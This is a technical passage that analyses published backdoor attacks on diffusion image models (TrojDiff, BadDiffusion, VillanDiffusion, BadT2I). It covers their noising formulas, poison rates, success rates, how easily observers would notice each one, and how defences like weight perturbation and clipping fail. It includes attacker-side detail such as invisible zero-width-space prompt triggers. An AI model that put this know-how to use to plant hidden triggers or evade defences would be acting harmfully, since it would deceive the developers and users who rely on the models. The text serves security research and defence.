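The high FID of the Out-D2D attack on CIFAR-10 could also result from the larger extra batch used for the eights. Trojan samples make up a third of each training step in this attack, but only about a tenth in the other two. Ordinary images therefore have less influence on each update, which could lower the quality of the ordinary images the network generates, even if it has capacity to spare. Running the Out-D2D attack with a smaller batch of eights, or in a larger network, would help separate the two explanations.

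### Why the success rates are not comparable

The next table covers images generated from Trojan noise. Each In-D2D and Out-D2D cell gives attack precision, then ASR. The rows for real images give the same measures for test photographs or digits of the target class.

| Images | In-D2D | Out-D2D | D2I, mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test images, CIFAR-10 set-up | 73.20%, 90.00% | 77.00%, 99.43% | – |
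| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 75.85%, 84.70% | 75.40%, 99.55% | 0.0000125 |
| DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 77.90%, 84.40% | 64.95%, 98.15% | 0.0000400 |
| Real test images, CelebA set-up | 71.92%, 89.62% | 77.21%, 99.59% | – |
| DDPM, CelebA | 83.40%, 94.65% | 72.30%, 99.45% | 0.000138 |
| DDIM, CelebA | 79.00%, 93.20% | 65.80%, 98.85% | 0.000351 |

With DDPM on CIFAR-10, TrojDiff's ASR is 84.70% for horses and 99.55% for eights. Most of this gap comes from the classifiers used to measure ASR. The CIFAR-10 classifier recognises only 90.00% of real test horses, so a model that generated perfectly realistic horses would score about 90%. The digit classifier recognises 99.43% of real eights. The ASR for horses is therefore 5.3 percentage points below the rate for real images, and the ASR for eights is slightly above it.

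The In-D2D attack's average shortfall of 5.3 points comes from the patch trigger, with which ASR is 79.3%. With the blended trigger, ASR is 90.1%, the same as for real horses within the margin of chance.

The baseline ASRs also differ. If the trigger had no effect on a CIFAR-10 model, about one image in ten would still be a horse, so ASR would be roughly 10%. The corresponding figure for the eights is unknown. A digit classifier must assign every image to some digit, even a photograph of a frog, and it may classify a fair number of photographs as eights.

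On CelebA, the triggered faces have a higher ASR than real faces of the target class. Chen and colleagues conclude that the generated images are closer to the training data than the test images are. The scores would look the same if the model mostly generated clear examples of the class, with thick make-up and broad smiles, and left out the borderline faces that a classifier tends to get wrong. A measure of variety in the triggered images would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

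The CelebA classifier is also unreliable, with an accuracy of 80.24%. It presumably assigns some faces to the target class by mistake, so a face generated with the trigger can count as a success even if it lacks one of the three attributes.

Attack precision, which does not depend on a classifier's decision boundaries, gives the opposite ranking to ASR. In all four settings, the In-D2D attack scores higher than real test images of its class, and the Out-D2D attack scores lower. Out-D2D's shortfall is 1.6 points with DDPM on CIFAR-10 but more than 11 points with DDIM on either data set. Chen and colleagues mention only "a slight drop" in their discussion of DDPM and do not comment on the larger drop with DDIM.

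The high ASR is compatible with the lower attack precision because a classifier can still label a digit as an eight when its strokes are slightly wrong or its black background is imperfect, even though the image may not look like anything in MNIST. These results suggest that the Out-D2D attack reliably produces the right class but reproduces the details of the outside distribution less well, especially with DDIM.

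Summaries of TrojDiff often lose these distinctions. The paper's own introduction states that ASR in the Out-D2D attack is always above 98%, but it is 97.6% for the blended trigger with DDIM on CIFAR-10. In their survey, Truong and colleagues say that TrojDiff achieves an ASR of more than 99% on both data sets and increases FID by 0.20. That ASR fits only the Out-D2D attack, and 0.20 is the largest average FID increase for DDPM on CIFAR-10. They also describe the target as one particular image, but Chen and colleagues report no ASR for that kind of target.

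### How close the single image comes

In the D2I attack with DDPM on CIFAR-10, the mean square error averages 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0035 per value, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The worst result, 5.95 × 10⁻⁴ for the patch trigger with DDIM on CelebA, corresponds to about six steps, which would be hard to see.

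Later papers turn this error into a success rate by counting an image as a success if its error is below a set limit. The limit is 0.001 in *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) and 0.05 in *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), which concerns Trojans that pass from one diffusion model to another when developers merge them. The Mickey Mouse with a grey square in the corner, which TrojDiff produces when the patch contains no noise, has an error of about 0.0024 on CIFAR-10 with DDPM, so it would count as a success only under the *DiffSafeMerge* limit.

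An average error also limits how many images can fail completely. If more than 1.2% of the images had an error of 0.05 or above, the average would exceed 0.0006. So even in TrojDiff's worst D2I experiment, at least 98.8% of the triggered images would count as successes by the looser limit, provided the pixel scales match. This makes the D2I attack about as reliable as the Out-D2D attack, although it doesn't show how the two compare in difficulty.

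### Results from other teams

Two other teams have run TrojDiff, and their results differ. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, tested only the fixed-image version, using CIFAR-10, DDPM and the blended Hello Kitty trigger, with a picture of a cat as the target. The error was 0.07, which is more than 5,000 times the average that Chen and colleagues report for DDPM on CIFAR-10 and exceeds even the limit of 0.05. FID on clean noise was 19.71.

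Lin and colleagues computed the FID of 19.71 from 10,000 images instead of 50,000 and with different software settings, so it is less alarming than it looks. The other three attacks they ran on this kind of model had FIDs between 13.50 and 58.19. Their comparison did not include a model without a Trojan, so it cannot show how much of the 19.71 is due to the attack.

The error of 0.07 is harder to explain. It stayed the same when they varied the poison rate from 10% to 90%, while BadDiffusion's error fell from 0.02 to about 0.0000025. They suggest that TrojDiff is insensitive to the poison rate because it adds Trojan samples to the data set instead of altering existing ones. That could account for the steady FID, but it does not explain why many more examples of the cat failed to make the triggered images more accurate. An error that stays constant across poison rates suggests a mismatch in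 the set-up, perhaps between the training code and the sampler, rather than a Trojan that needed more training.

Jiang and colleagues' results support this reading. They trained models for all three outcomes with the original settings, keeping the horses, the made-up faces and Mickey Mouse but replacing the eight with a seven. They then removed the Trojans and recorded how far ASR fell. On CIFAR-10, the average fall across models was 1.00 with DDPM and 0.91 with DDIM. On CelebA, it was 0.89 with DDPM and 0.78 with DDIM. ASR cannot fall by more than its starting value, so the average ASR before removal was at least this high. A fall of 1.00 means that practically every triggered image had counted as a success, which for Mickey Mouse requires an error below 0.001.

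If that average includes the horses, as the description suggests, nearly all of them passed as well. Chen and colleagues reported an ASR of 84.70% for the same target. Their classifier is 93.36% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the one in *Diff-Cleanse* is 97.88% accurate, so some of the difference between the two papers' results may come from the classifiers rather than the attack.

Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so neither set of TrojDiff results shows how much the figures would vary between training runs. With 10,000 generated images, chance in sampling accounts for less than half a percentage point of ASR, but retraining with a different random seed might change it by more. *DiffSafeMerge* reports the mean and spread over three training runs with different seeds, and an interval for the success rate. Similar figures for TrojDiff would show whether the small differences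 in FID between outcomes are real.

### What an attacker gains and what an observer would notice

Chen and colleagues did not test how noticeable the three outcomes are, so the comparison here is based only on the definitions. It assumes that the attacker can feed Trojan noise to a model whose output other people see.

The D2I attack gives the attacker complete control over the content. An attacker could make a company's image service produce one particular offensive picture, which fits Jiang and colleagues' concern about reputational damage and legal trouble. The Out-D2D attack lets an attacker generate an unlimited number of varied images of a kind that nobody would expect from the model's training data and published samples. Eights are a harmless stand-in for material that the publisher would never have included.

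With the In-D2D attack, the triggered model produces only images that it could already produce, so the attacker controls only how often they appear. This is of little use for embarrassing anyone, but it could matter if a developer uses the images as training data. For example, a face generator that draws only smiling faces with heavy make-up when triggered could unbalance a synthetic data set without adding any unusual images to it.

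The order is roughly reversed for concealment. Suppose that one run in twenty uses Trojan noise, the trigger always works, and an observer looks at 100 images from a CIFAR-10 model:

- **D2I:** About five of the images are nearly identical. The observer can discover this by comparing the images with one another, without knowing anything about the training data, and simple software could do it.
- **Out-D2D:** About five of the images are eights, all of them different. The observer has to know that the model should not produce digits. This is obvious among photographs of frogs and lorries, but it would be much less obvious if the outside class were another animal.
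- **In-D2D:** About 14 or 15 of the images are horses, where the normal number is 10. Ordinary variation in a sample of 100 is about three either way, so this would not look unusual. The observer would need around 400 images, a count of each class and the correct proportions to be reasonably sure of a surplus.

How easily someone notices the attack depends on how often runs use Trojan noise as much as on what they generate. If every run used it, ten images would be enough to expose the In-D2D attack, since nine of them might be horses. Mickey Mouse stands out among photographs the first time he appears because he is out of place. If the attacker instead chose an ordinary photograph of a dog as the single image, only its repetition would be noticeable.

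Failures are also harder to notice in the In-D2D attack. If the trigger produces a deer instead of a horse, the result still looks like an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, whereas a failed eight or a damaged Mickey Mouse may not resemble anything in the training data.

Detectors that look for repeated outputs use the same difference. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, count two images as similar at a score of 0.9 when the target is a single image, but have to lower the threshold to 0.75 when the target is a class.

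### Limits of the test cases

These results all come from images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. Lin and colleagues tried two related attacks, BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, on faces of 256 × 256 pixels and got errors of 0.26 and 0.35 after 50 passes through half-poisoned data. They suggest that larger images may need longer training. They did not test TrojDiff, so its behaviour at higher resolution is still unknown.

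TrojDiff also tests each outcome on very few targets. It uses one class per data set for the In-D2D attack and one digit as the only outside distribution. The eights are a particularly easy choice because they are pale strokes on a black background and vary much less than photographs. A success rate of 99% may show that simple images are easy to learn, not that a model readily learns material from outside its training data. Jiang and colleagues' sevens have the same limitation. Photographs of an animal that CIFAR-10 does not contain would allow a fairer comparison with the horses and a harder test of the idea about capacity.

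The CelebA target class combines three attributes, all common in the ordinary data, and the boundary between "heavy" and ordinary make-up is a matter of judgement. The experiments do not include a rare class, such as one that makes up 1% of the training images. A rarer class would put fewer Trojan samples in each batch of the In-D2D procedure, so the 100,000 training steps that were enough for horses might not be enough.

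## How BadDiffusion achieves the effect with the ordinary sampler

BadDiffusion trains the network to include the trigger's subtraction in its prediction, so the ordinary DDPM sampler removes the trigger together with the noise. An attacker can therefore publish the weights without distributing any code. TrojDiff needs its own sampler to subtract the trigger because its network predicts only the random part of the Trojan noise.

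Both attacks appeared at CVPR 2023, a computer vision conference. Chou and colleagues describe BadDiffusion as the first study of how diffusion models stand up to such attacks, while Chen and colleagues call TrojDiff the first Trojan attack on diffusion models. The BadDiffusion preprint came out in December 2022, three months before TrojDiff's. BadDiffusion's claim to be first depends on excluding an even earlier attack on text-guided models, which Chou and colleagues mention but set aside because it changes only the text encoder and not the diffusion model.

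### The attacker and the user

Chou and colleagues assume a developer who downloads a public model as a starting point and accepts it once its FID matches the advertised score. The attacker publishes the model and controls everything before the download, including the training images, loss, learning rate and batch size.

The attacker can also start from someone else's clean model. Chou and colleagues consider this realistic because people already fine-tune others' models openly. Waifu Diffusion, for example, is a third party's fine-tuned version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion.

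This account explains how the Trojan reaches the developer, but not who adds the trigger to the starting noise, or to the damaged picture if the model is used for repair.

### Shifting the noise without narrowing it

Let y be the target image and r an image that contains the trigger. BadDiffusion makes its Trojan samples with the formula

x_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1−√ᾱ_t) · r + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

The target y fades out at the usual rate and r fades in to replace it, since their weights always add up to 1. The last term is the same as in ordinary training, so the variance is still 1−ᾱ_t and only the mean changes. At the last step, almost nothing of y is left, and x_T follows N(r, I). TrojDiff also reduces the standard deviation of the noise, to 0.6 in most of its experiments.

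The process is easier to understand with r subtracted from both sides:

x_t − r = √ᾱ_t · (y − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

This is the ordinary noising formula for the image y − r. In other words, BadDiffusion runs the same process as DDPM but measures everything from r instead of from zero. A single noising step follows directly:

x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + (1−√α_t) · r + √β_t · ε_t

Each step adds r with a weight of 1−√α_t, which the noise schedule already determines. Truong and colleagues point out that TrojDiff needs a separate schedule, k_t, for its trigger, while BadDiffusion reuses the noise schedule.

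During training, r is a photograph from the data set with the trigger pasted over some of its pixels, but generation starts from the trigger and noise alone. The derivation does not cover this difference, but the difference seems to do little harm, presumably because the photographs vary from sample to sample and the trigger is the only part of r that always accompanies the target.

### What the network learns to predict

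The correct backward step for the Trojan process is the ordinary DDPM step measured from r, which works out as

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (1−√α_t)·r − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε ) + σ_t·z

The ordinary sampler has no term in r and uses the network's output, ε_θ(x_t, t), in place of ε. The two agree if the network outputs ε + c_t·r instead of ε, where

c_t = (1−√α_t) · √(1−ᾱ_t) / (1−α_t)

Chou and colleagues leave the coefficient in this form. But 1−α_t is the product of 1−√α_t and 1+√α_t, so it simplifies to

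c_t = √(1−ᾱ_t) / (1+√α_t)

The denominator is always close to 2 because α_t never falls below 0.98. The coefficient therefore rises from 0.005 at the first noising step to about 0.5 at the noisiest steps. When the sampler starts from Trojan noise, the network's first prediction should contain the trigger at half strength. Later methods use this property to search for hidden triggers.

Training keeps the usual loss for clean samples and uses ‖ε + c_t·r − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² for Trojan samples. (The paper's formula for x_t in this loss weights r by √(1−ᾱ_t), but its own definition of the process requires 1−√ᾱ_t.) The derivation does not require y to be a single image, so an attacker could in principle draw it from a class of images. However, all the experiments use a fixed image, so they test only what Chen and colleagues call the D2I attack.

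The pixel from the TrojDiff example shows how the correction works. The trigger is white there (r = 1), the target is dark grey (y = −0.5) and ᾱ_t = 0.25. The Trojan sample is

x_t = 0.5·(−0.5) + 0.5·1 + 0.866·ε = 0.25 + 0.866·ε

An ordinary sample of the same dark grey pixel would be −0.25 + 0.866·ε, which has the same spread as the Trojan sample but a lower mean. The correct output for the Trojan sample is ε + 0.434. The sampler multiplies the extra 0.434 by (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t), about 0.0086 at this step, and so subtracts an extra 0.0037. This equals 1−√α_t, the amount of trigger that the matching noising step added.

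| | TrojDiff | BadDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan noise | N(μ, γ²I) | N(r, I) |
| Weight of the trigger term at step t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 1−√ᾱ_t |
| Network predicts | ε | ε + c_t·r |
| Sampler | the attacker's own | ordinary DDPM |

### Why the coefficient is a half, and what follows for DDIM

Predicting half the trigger is enough to remove all of it because DDPM subtracts about twice as much of the predicted noise at each step as DDIM does, then adds fresh noise to make up the difference. Anything extra in the prediction therefore has about twice the effect it would have under DDIM. DDIM adds no fresh noise, so it would need a prediction containing about twice as much of r.

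BadDiffusion's own tests show that it depends on the DDPM sampler. With the stop-sign trigger, a poison rate of 10% and the trigger pattern itself as the target, the mean square error was 0.0095 with DDPM and 0.128 with DDIM. The error for an untouched model was 0.148, so the Trojan hardly worked with DDIM. It did no better with two other fast samplers.

Chou and colleagues first attributed this to a difference in how these samplers treat successive steps. In *VillanDiffusion*, they instead traced it to the missing factor of two and adjusted the coefficient to suit the sampler. The attacker therefore has to guess which kind of sampler will run the model, but does not have to supply one.

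### How much poisoning the attack needs

For the main experiments, Chou and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 model that Google had published and trained it for another 50 epochs, or passes through the data set. The trigger was a grey box or a stop sign, 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. They paired each trigger with five targets, including a shoe, a hat and the trigger pattern itself.

The table gives the range over all ten pairs, with the results for each pair averaged over three training runs. SSIM measures how similar the triggered images are to the target in structure, and is 1 for an identical image. The FID scores come from only 10,000 generated images, so they are not comparable with those in the TrojDiff paper.

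| Poison rate | FID, clean noise | Mean square error, triggered | SSIM, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.83 | 0.11–0.34 | about 0 |
| 5% | 8.09–9.92 | 0.051–0.17 | 0.27–0.65 |
| 10% | 7.42–10.98 | 0.0026–0.0095 | 0.92–0.99 |
| 20% | 7.68–12.86 | 0.000012–0.00071 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50% | 7.68–20.10 | 0.000003–0.000024 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 7.22–55.42 | 0.000002–0.000010 | 1.00 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a 5% poison rate is enough in most settings, which is too optimistic for a model fine-tuned for 50 epochs. The average SSIM at that rate ranges from 0.27 to 0.65. If each triggered run either produces the target or misses it completely, between a quarter and two thirds of runs succeed, and the mean squared errors are consistent with this. Results at 5% also seem unstable. For the grey box trigger and the hat target, one table gives an SSIM of 0.31 and another gives 0.68 with the same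 number of epochs. At 10%, all ten trigger-target pairs work well.

With longer training, a 5% share of Trojan samples is enough. Two models that Chou and colleagues trained from scratch for 400 epochs with this share had SSIM scores of 0.999 and 1.00. The total number of Trojan samples may matter more than their share. On a data set of 50,000 images, training at 5% uses a million Trojan samples over 400 epochs, compared with 125,000 over 50 epochs.

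A bigger trigger seems to help as well. In a separate test, apparently also at 5%, a grey box of 18 × 18 pixels gave SSIM scores of 0.89 to 0.94. A 4 × 4 box scored 0.14 for the shoe and 0.03 for the hat.

Fine-tuning is still the better choice for an attacker who can use a higher poison rate, because it needs an eighth of the training and gives a much lower FID. At a poison rate of 20%, for instance, the model with the hat as its target had an FID of 8.89 after fine-tuning and 19.53 after training from scratch. Both versions reproduced the hat almost perfectly.

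Chou and colleagues add that ten epochs can be enough, and give the hat at a 20% poison rate as an example. But the SSIM was only 0.61 after ten epochs and took another ten to reach 0.97. At a poison rate of 50%, ten epochs were enough. With batches of 128 images, 50 epochs are about 20,000 training steps, and TrojDiff's horses still had an ASR of zero after that many steps. This does not show that BadDiffusion trains faster, because a single hat is presumably easier to learn than a class of horses.

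### Why the Trojaned models score better than the clean one

At poison rates of 5% and 10%, every Trojaned model has a lower FID than the untouched one. The Trojaned models also had 50 more epochs of training than the untouched one, so their lower FID is not evidence that the Trojan improved them.

Chou and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on clean images alone, which is the right comparison, but their reported result is contradictory. They give the FID as "about 28.59" and call this better than the untouched model's score of 14.83, although lower is better. The intended value may be 8.59, which would fit the wording and place the Trojaned models close to the fine-tuned clean one, but this is a guess. Without the correct number, the Trojan's own effect on image quality is unknown.

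At a 90% poison rate, FID is between 12 and 55 with the grey box trigger but stays below 8 with the stop sign. Chou and colleagues suggest that a simple trigger makes training more likely to collapse. They also find that colourful or complex targets do less damage than plain ones. An attacker who wants to keep benign performance high therefore has little reason to choose the plainest pattern.

### Larger faces and damaged pictures

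The other main test used CelebA-HQ, a set of 256 × 256-pixel face images, with a pair of glasses as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target. Chou and colleagues again fine-tuned a public model by Google, this time for 100 epochs. They ran each setting once.

At a poison rate of 20%, the mean square error was 0.0033, compared with 0.385 for the untouched model, and Chou and colleagues consider this sufficient. At 50%, it was 0.000017. FID improved from 8.43 to between 7.25 and 7.51, again without a fine-tuned clean model for comparison. The result at 20% does not hold for every pair of trigger and target. With the grey box and the hat, the error at 20% was still 0.066, about a quarter of the untouched model's, and fell to 0.001 only at 30%.

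Chou and colleagues also used a Trojaned CIFAR-10 model to restore pictures they had damaged by adding noise or cutting out lines or boxes. The model restored a picture normally unless it contained the trigger, a stop sign, in which case the model produced the target. Here, whoever submits the picture can supply the trigger without access to the starting noise.

### Disturbing the weights to expose the target

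The first of the paper's two countermeasures is Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), a method for classifiers. It is based on the idea that perturbing a Trojaned classifier's weights in the right way will make it assign every input to the attacker's class. Chou and colleagues tested whether perturbing a Trojaned diffusion model's weights would similarly make it produce the target without the trigger. They used ANP only to detect the Trojan and did not report removing any neurons.

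The attack worked only briefly, if at all. At a poison rate of 50% and a learning rate of 0.0001, the error between the model's output and the true target fell to 0.013 in the third epoch, then rose to 0.106 in the fourth. In a similar run at a 5% poison rate, the final output was a black image. Doubling the learning rate at 5% poisoning made the error grow from the first epoch to the last.

Even the good results would be hard to use in practice. Chou and colleagues could pick the best epoch because they knew the target. A defender who does not know it would see a series of changing pictures and have to decide which, if any, the attacker had planted.

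### Clipping the image at every step

Chou and colleagues write that they found the second countermeasure by accident. It clips values to the range of real pixels, −1 to 1, at every sampling step, and doesn't require retraining or knowledge of the trigger.

In the conference version of the paper, the sampler clips the noisy image x_{t−1}, while in a later version of the preprint it clips the estimate of the finished image, x̂_0, before using it. The later description is more plausible. About a third of the values in early noisy images fall outside the clipping range even in normal use, so cutting them off at every step would probably damage ordinary images, yet the reported FID hardly changes.

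With the grey box and a poison rate of 20%, clipping lowered SSIM from 1.00 to 0.28 for the hat, and from 0.996 to 0.33 for a second target. It changed FID by at most about 0.1. If each triggered run again either produces the target or fails to, the Trojan still worked in roughly three runs out of ten. Clipping also became less effective as the poison rate rose, and at 70%, SSIM for the second target was still 0.59 with clipping.

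Chou and colleagues suggest that clipping weakens the trigger and returns the sampler to its normal course, but they leave the details for later work. The coefficient c_t offers an explanation. If the network's output is ε + c_t·r, the ordinary estimate of the finished image is

x̂_0 = y + [ (1−√ᾱ_t − c_t·√(1−ᾱ_t)) / √ᾱ_t ] · r

At the start of sampling, the number in square brackets is about 77, so a white trigger pixel gives an estimate of roughly 77, even though the maximum pixel value is 1.

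The attack depends on this oversized estimate. Each early step shrinks the trigger in the image by about 1%, and the sampler restores most of that loss by adding the estimate multiplied by a very small weight. Clipping cuts the estimate from 77 to 1, so the trigger fades. After the first 100 of 1000 steps, about 40% of the trigger is left, compared with 98% in the Trojan process. The network was seldom trained on such a weak trigger at that noise level, so it may process the image as an ordinary one. In normal use, the estimates should already be close to the range of real pixels, so clipping changes little.

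A DDPM service that already clips its estimates would therefore unintentionally block most BadDiffusion triggers. But Chou and colleagues doubt that clipping would stop attackers who prepare for it or use more advanced attacks, and later results support this doubt.

In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues tried clipping with several samplers that, like DDIM, add no fresh noise. In most cases the Trojan still worked, while FID on clean noise rose sharply. FID stayed stable only with the DDPM sampler.

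Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) tested clipping on triggers too faint to see in the noise in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*. They alternated between adjusting the trigger and training the network, and limited the trigger to 0.2 at any pixel. With DDIM, a poison rate of 5% and the hat as the target, clipping raised the mean square error only from 0.0031 to 0.0035. At poison rates of 40% and 50%, it made no measurable difference. ANP failed as well, and its error never fell below 0.19.

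The same kind of calculation explains why clipping has so little effect here. Li and colleagues use the larger coefficient that DDIM needs, close to √(1−ᾱ_t), which makes the estimate roughly y − (1−√ᾱ_t)·r. The estimate differs from the target by no more than the trigger, at most 0.2 per pixel, so almost nothing lies outside the clipping range.

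## Text triggers and other samplers in VillanDiffusion and BadT2I

BadDiffusion trains the network to correct for the trigger in a way that suits only the DDPM sampler. *VillanDiffusion*, which Chou, Chen and Ho presented at NeurIPS in 2023, extends the attack to other samplers, other ways of adding noise and models that take a text prompt. BadT2I, from the same year, avoids the sampler problem because it puts the trigger in the prompt and does not change the starting noise.

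### A common form for noise triggers

TrojDiff and BadDiffusion both build their Trojan samples from a target image x_0, standard Gaussian noise ε and a trigger δ. One formula covers both:

x_t = a(t)·x_0 + b(t)·ε + c(t)·δ

The attacks differ only in the three coefficients.

| Process | a(t), image | b(t), noise | c(t), trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 0 |
| TrojDiff | √ᾱ_t | γ·√(1−ᾱ_t) | (1−γ)·√(1−ᾱ_t) |
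| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 1−√ᾱ_t |

In the last row, δ stands for the image r that contains the trigger.

VillanDiffusion starts from a content schedule, a noise schedule and a correction term, which correspond to a, b and c, and derives the coefficients for a single noising step from them. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a similar formula to describe VillanDiffusion and two other attacks, though it appears to use b for the trigger and c for the noise.

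### Matching the correction to the sampler

An attacker who keeps the ordinary a(t) and b(t) only has to make the sampler remove the third term at the right rate. The DDIM formula shows what the network must predict to achieve this.

Dividing x_t by a(t) gives the target image at full strength, plus noise with weight b(t)/a(t) and the trigger with weight c(t)/a(t). In these units, a DDIM step from t to an earlier step s subtracts the predicted noise multiplied by the fall in b/a. Over the same step, the trigger should shrink by the fall in c/a. The network therefore has to predict ε + κ·δ, where

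κ = [ c(t)/a(t) − c(s)/a(s) ] / [ b(t)/a(t) − b(s)/a(s) ]

With BadDiffusion's coefficients and very small steps, κ equals √(1−ᾱ_t). At the step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, κ is 0.866, about twice the 0.434 that suits DDPM. Longer steps change κ only slightly. If DDIM jumps 20 steps from that point, as in a 50-step run, the exact value is 0.855. The attacker can therefore train with the small-step value without knowing how many steps a user will choose, unless the user chooses very few.

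The attacker still has to choose between DDIM and DDPM before training, because the network makes only one prediction for a given input.

The same calculation applies to score-based models, a related family that VillanDiffusion also covers. Some of these leave the image at full strength and keep increasing the noise, so a(t) = 1 and b(t) rises far above 1. A trigger of fixed strength would be hard to detect in that much noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 and the trigger adds 1 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, even an ideal test would confuse clean noise and Trojan noise nearly 30% of the time. The trigger therefore has to grow with the noise, and if c(t) = b(t), κ is 1 at every step.

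The same formula also applies to latent diffusion models. These models add and remove noise in a compressed (latent) version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into the finished picture. The target x_0 becomes the latent version of the target image, and a noise trigger becomes a pattern in the latent noise.

An attack can fail on a model that its formula covers. Lin and colleagues, for example, got poor results with VillanDiffusion on larger face images.

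### What changes when the trigger is in the prompt

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model with one more input. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, p, and the network receives them at every denoising step together with the noisy compressed image z_t and the step number. The sampler usually strengthens the prompt's influence by running the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, ∅:

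ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · ( ε_θ(z_t, t, p) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) )

The guidance scale s is at least 1. If a hidden word or character in the prompt changes the network's prediction, the sampler multiplies that change by s, just as it does for any other word.

A prompt trigger leaves the starting noise unchanged, so c(t) = 0 and the sampler has no trigger to subtract. It should therefore work with any sampler that works for ordinary prompts. Unlike a trigger in the starting noise, it also works through a web service that accepts only text. VillanDiffusion includes caption triggers as one of its cases, and BadT2I uses only text triggers.

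### The three targets of BadT2I

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) planted Trojans in Stable Diffusion v1.4 by fine-tuning the network that predicts the noise. Despite the phrase "data poisoning" in the title, the attacker controls the whole training process, either as a contractor who trains the model for a client or as the publisher of a model that others download.

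BadT2I usually uses a zero-width space at the start of the prompt as its trigger. This character is invisible on screen, but the text encoder still processes it. Someone who copied a prompt from a web page could paste in the trigger without noticing.

In the losses below, p* is a prompt that contains the trigger, and ε_0 is a frozen copy of the network from before the attack.

**Pixel target.** The triggered model adds a fixed patch of 128 × 128 pixels to the upper left corner of whatever the prompt describes. That is a sixteenth of Stable Diffusion's usual 512 × 512 image. The attacker pastes the patch onto ordinary training images, adds the trigger to their captions and minimises

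‖ε_θ(z_t, t, p*) − ε‖²

This is the ordinary loss on altered image-caption pairs. In the common formula, x_0 is the patched image and c(t) is zero.

**Object target.** The triggered model replaces one kind of object with another, for example a dog with a cat. For this the attacker needs 250 captioned images of each. The training code takes a cat picture, changes "cat" to "dog" in its caption and adds the trigger. It then minimises

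‖ε_θ(z_t, t, p*_dog) − ε_0(z_t, t, p_cat)‖²

The frozen copy receives the same noisy picture with its original caption, so the network being trained learns to respond to "dog" plus the trigger as the frozen copy responds to "cat".

**Style target.** The triggered model gives every picture a chosen look, such as that of a watercolour. The training images are ordinary ones, and p_style is the original caption with the name of the style added:

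‖ε_θ(z_t, t, p*) − ε_0(z_t, t, p_style)‖²

Zhai and colleagues use the frozen copy for objects because the network might memorise a training set of only 500 images. This is a real risk, since 8,000 steps with batches of 16 go through those images about 256 times. For styles, the frozen copy is necessary because the training photographs are not watercolours. The noise mixed into them carries no information about watercolour, so the network can learn the style only from the frozen copy's response to the word.

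The object attack depended on meaning as well as spelling. When Zhai and colleagues put the trigger in front of a prompt with "puppy", the model drew a kitten, although "puppy" did not appear in the attack's training data. They also mapped the trigger's influence on the picture. It was strongest on the patch for the pixel target, and on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears, for the object target. For the style target, it covered the whole picture.

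BadT2I's object attack mislabels its training data. Mismatched images and captions are often easy to detect, according to *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, but this matters little to the attacker, who trains the model privately and can delete the data afterwards.

### Keeping the model close to its original

All three attacks add a second loss for prompts without the trigger:

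‖ε_θ(z_t, t, p) − ε_0(z_t, t, p)‖²

The total loss is λ times the Trojan loss plus (1−λ) times the second loss, with λ = 0.5. For the object target, the second loss uses the dog pictures with their correct captions, so that a prompt for a dog without the trigger still produces a dog.

This regularisation compares the network's predictions with its own earlier ones instead of the true noise, so training pulls BadT2I's model back towards its original behaviour, regardless of how the data or code would otherwise change it. TrojDiff only mixes clean images into the training, which did not stop its CIFAR-10 models from drifting away from the downloaded model's quality.

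Zhai and colleagues tested this with the pixel target after 4,000 training steps. They compared models trained with different values of λ against models trained with only the ordinary loss on data with different poison rates. The regularised models had a lower FID and reproduced the patch more accurately. But training with the ordinary loss on altered data also planted a working Trojan, which suggests that an attacker with no control over training could achieve at least the pixel target.

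### Success rates and image quality

Zhai and colleagues trained the pixel attack for 2,000 steps, which took under two hours on four graphics cards. The other two attacks took 8,000. The table gives ASR for triggered prompts and FID for ordinary ones, with captions from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

| Target | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 12.97 |
| Patch: landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
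| Patch: smiling face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Dog to cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Black and white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

FID rises by at most 0.47 and falls slightly for both object targets, so the Trojan has no large effect on ordinary pictures as a set. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, and differences this small are weak evidence of which target does the least damage.

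The lower success rates for styles reflect a weakness in the attack. Zhai and colleagues measured these rates with a classifier trained on pictures that the untouched model had generated with and without the style in the prompt. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time. If half of those pictures had the style, it must have recognised at least 90% of the styled ones, so openly asking for a watercolour works far more often than using the trigger, which succeeds 60.1% of the time.

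The figure for objects is harder to interpret. The classifier learned from photographs that contained one of the two objects and has to choose one of them, so a picture with neither a dog nor a cat, or with a muddled animal, can still count as a success or a failure. The classifier's accuracy was also lower, at just over 90%.

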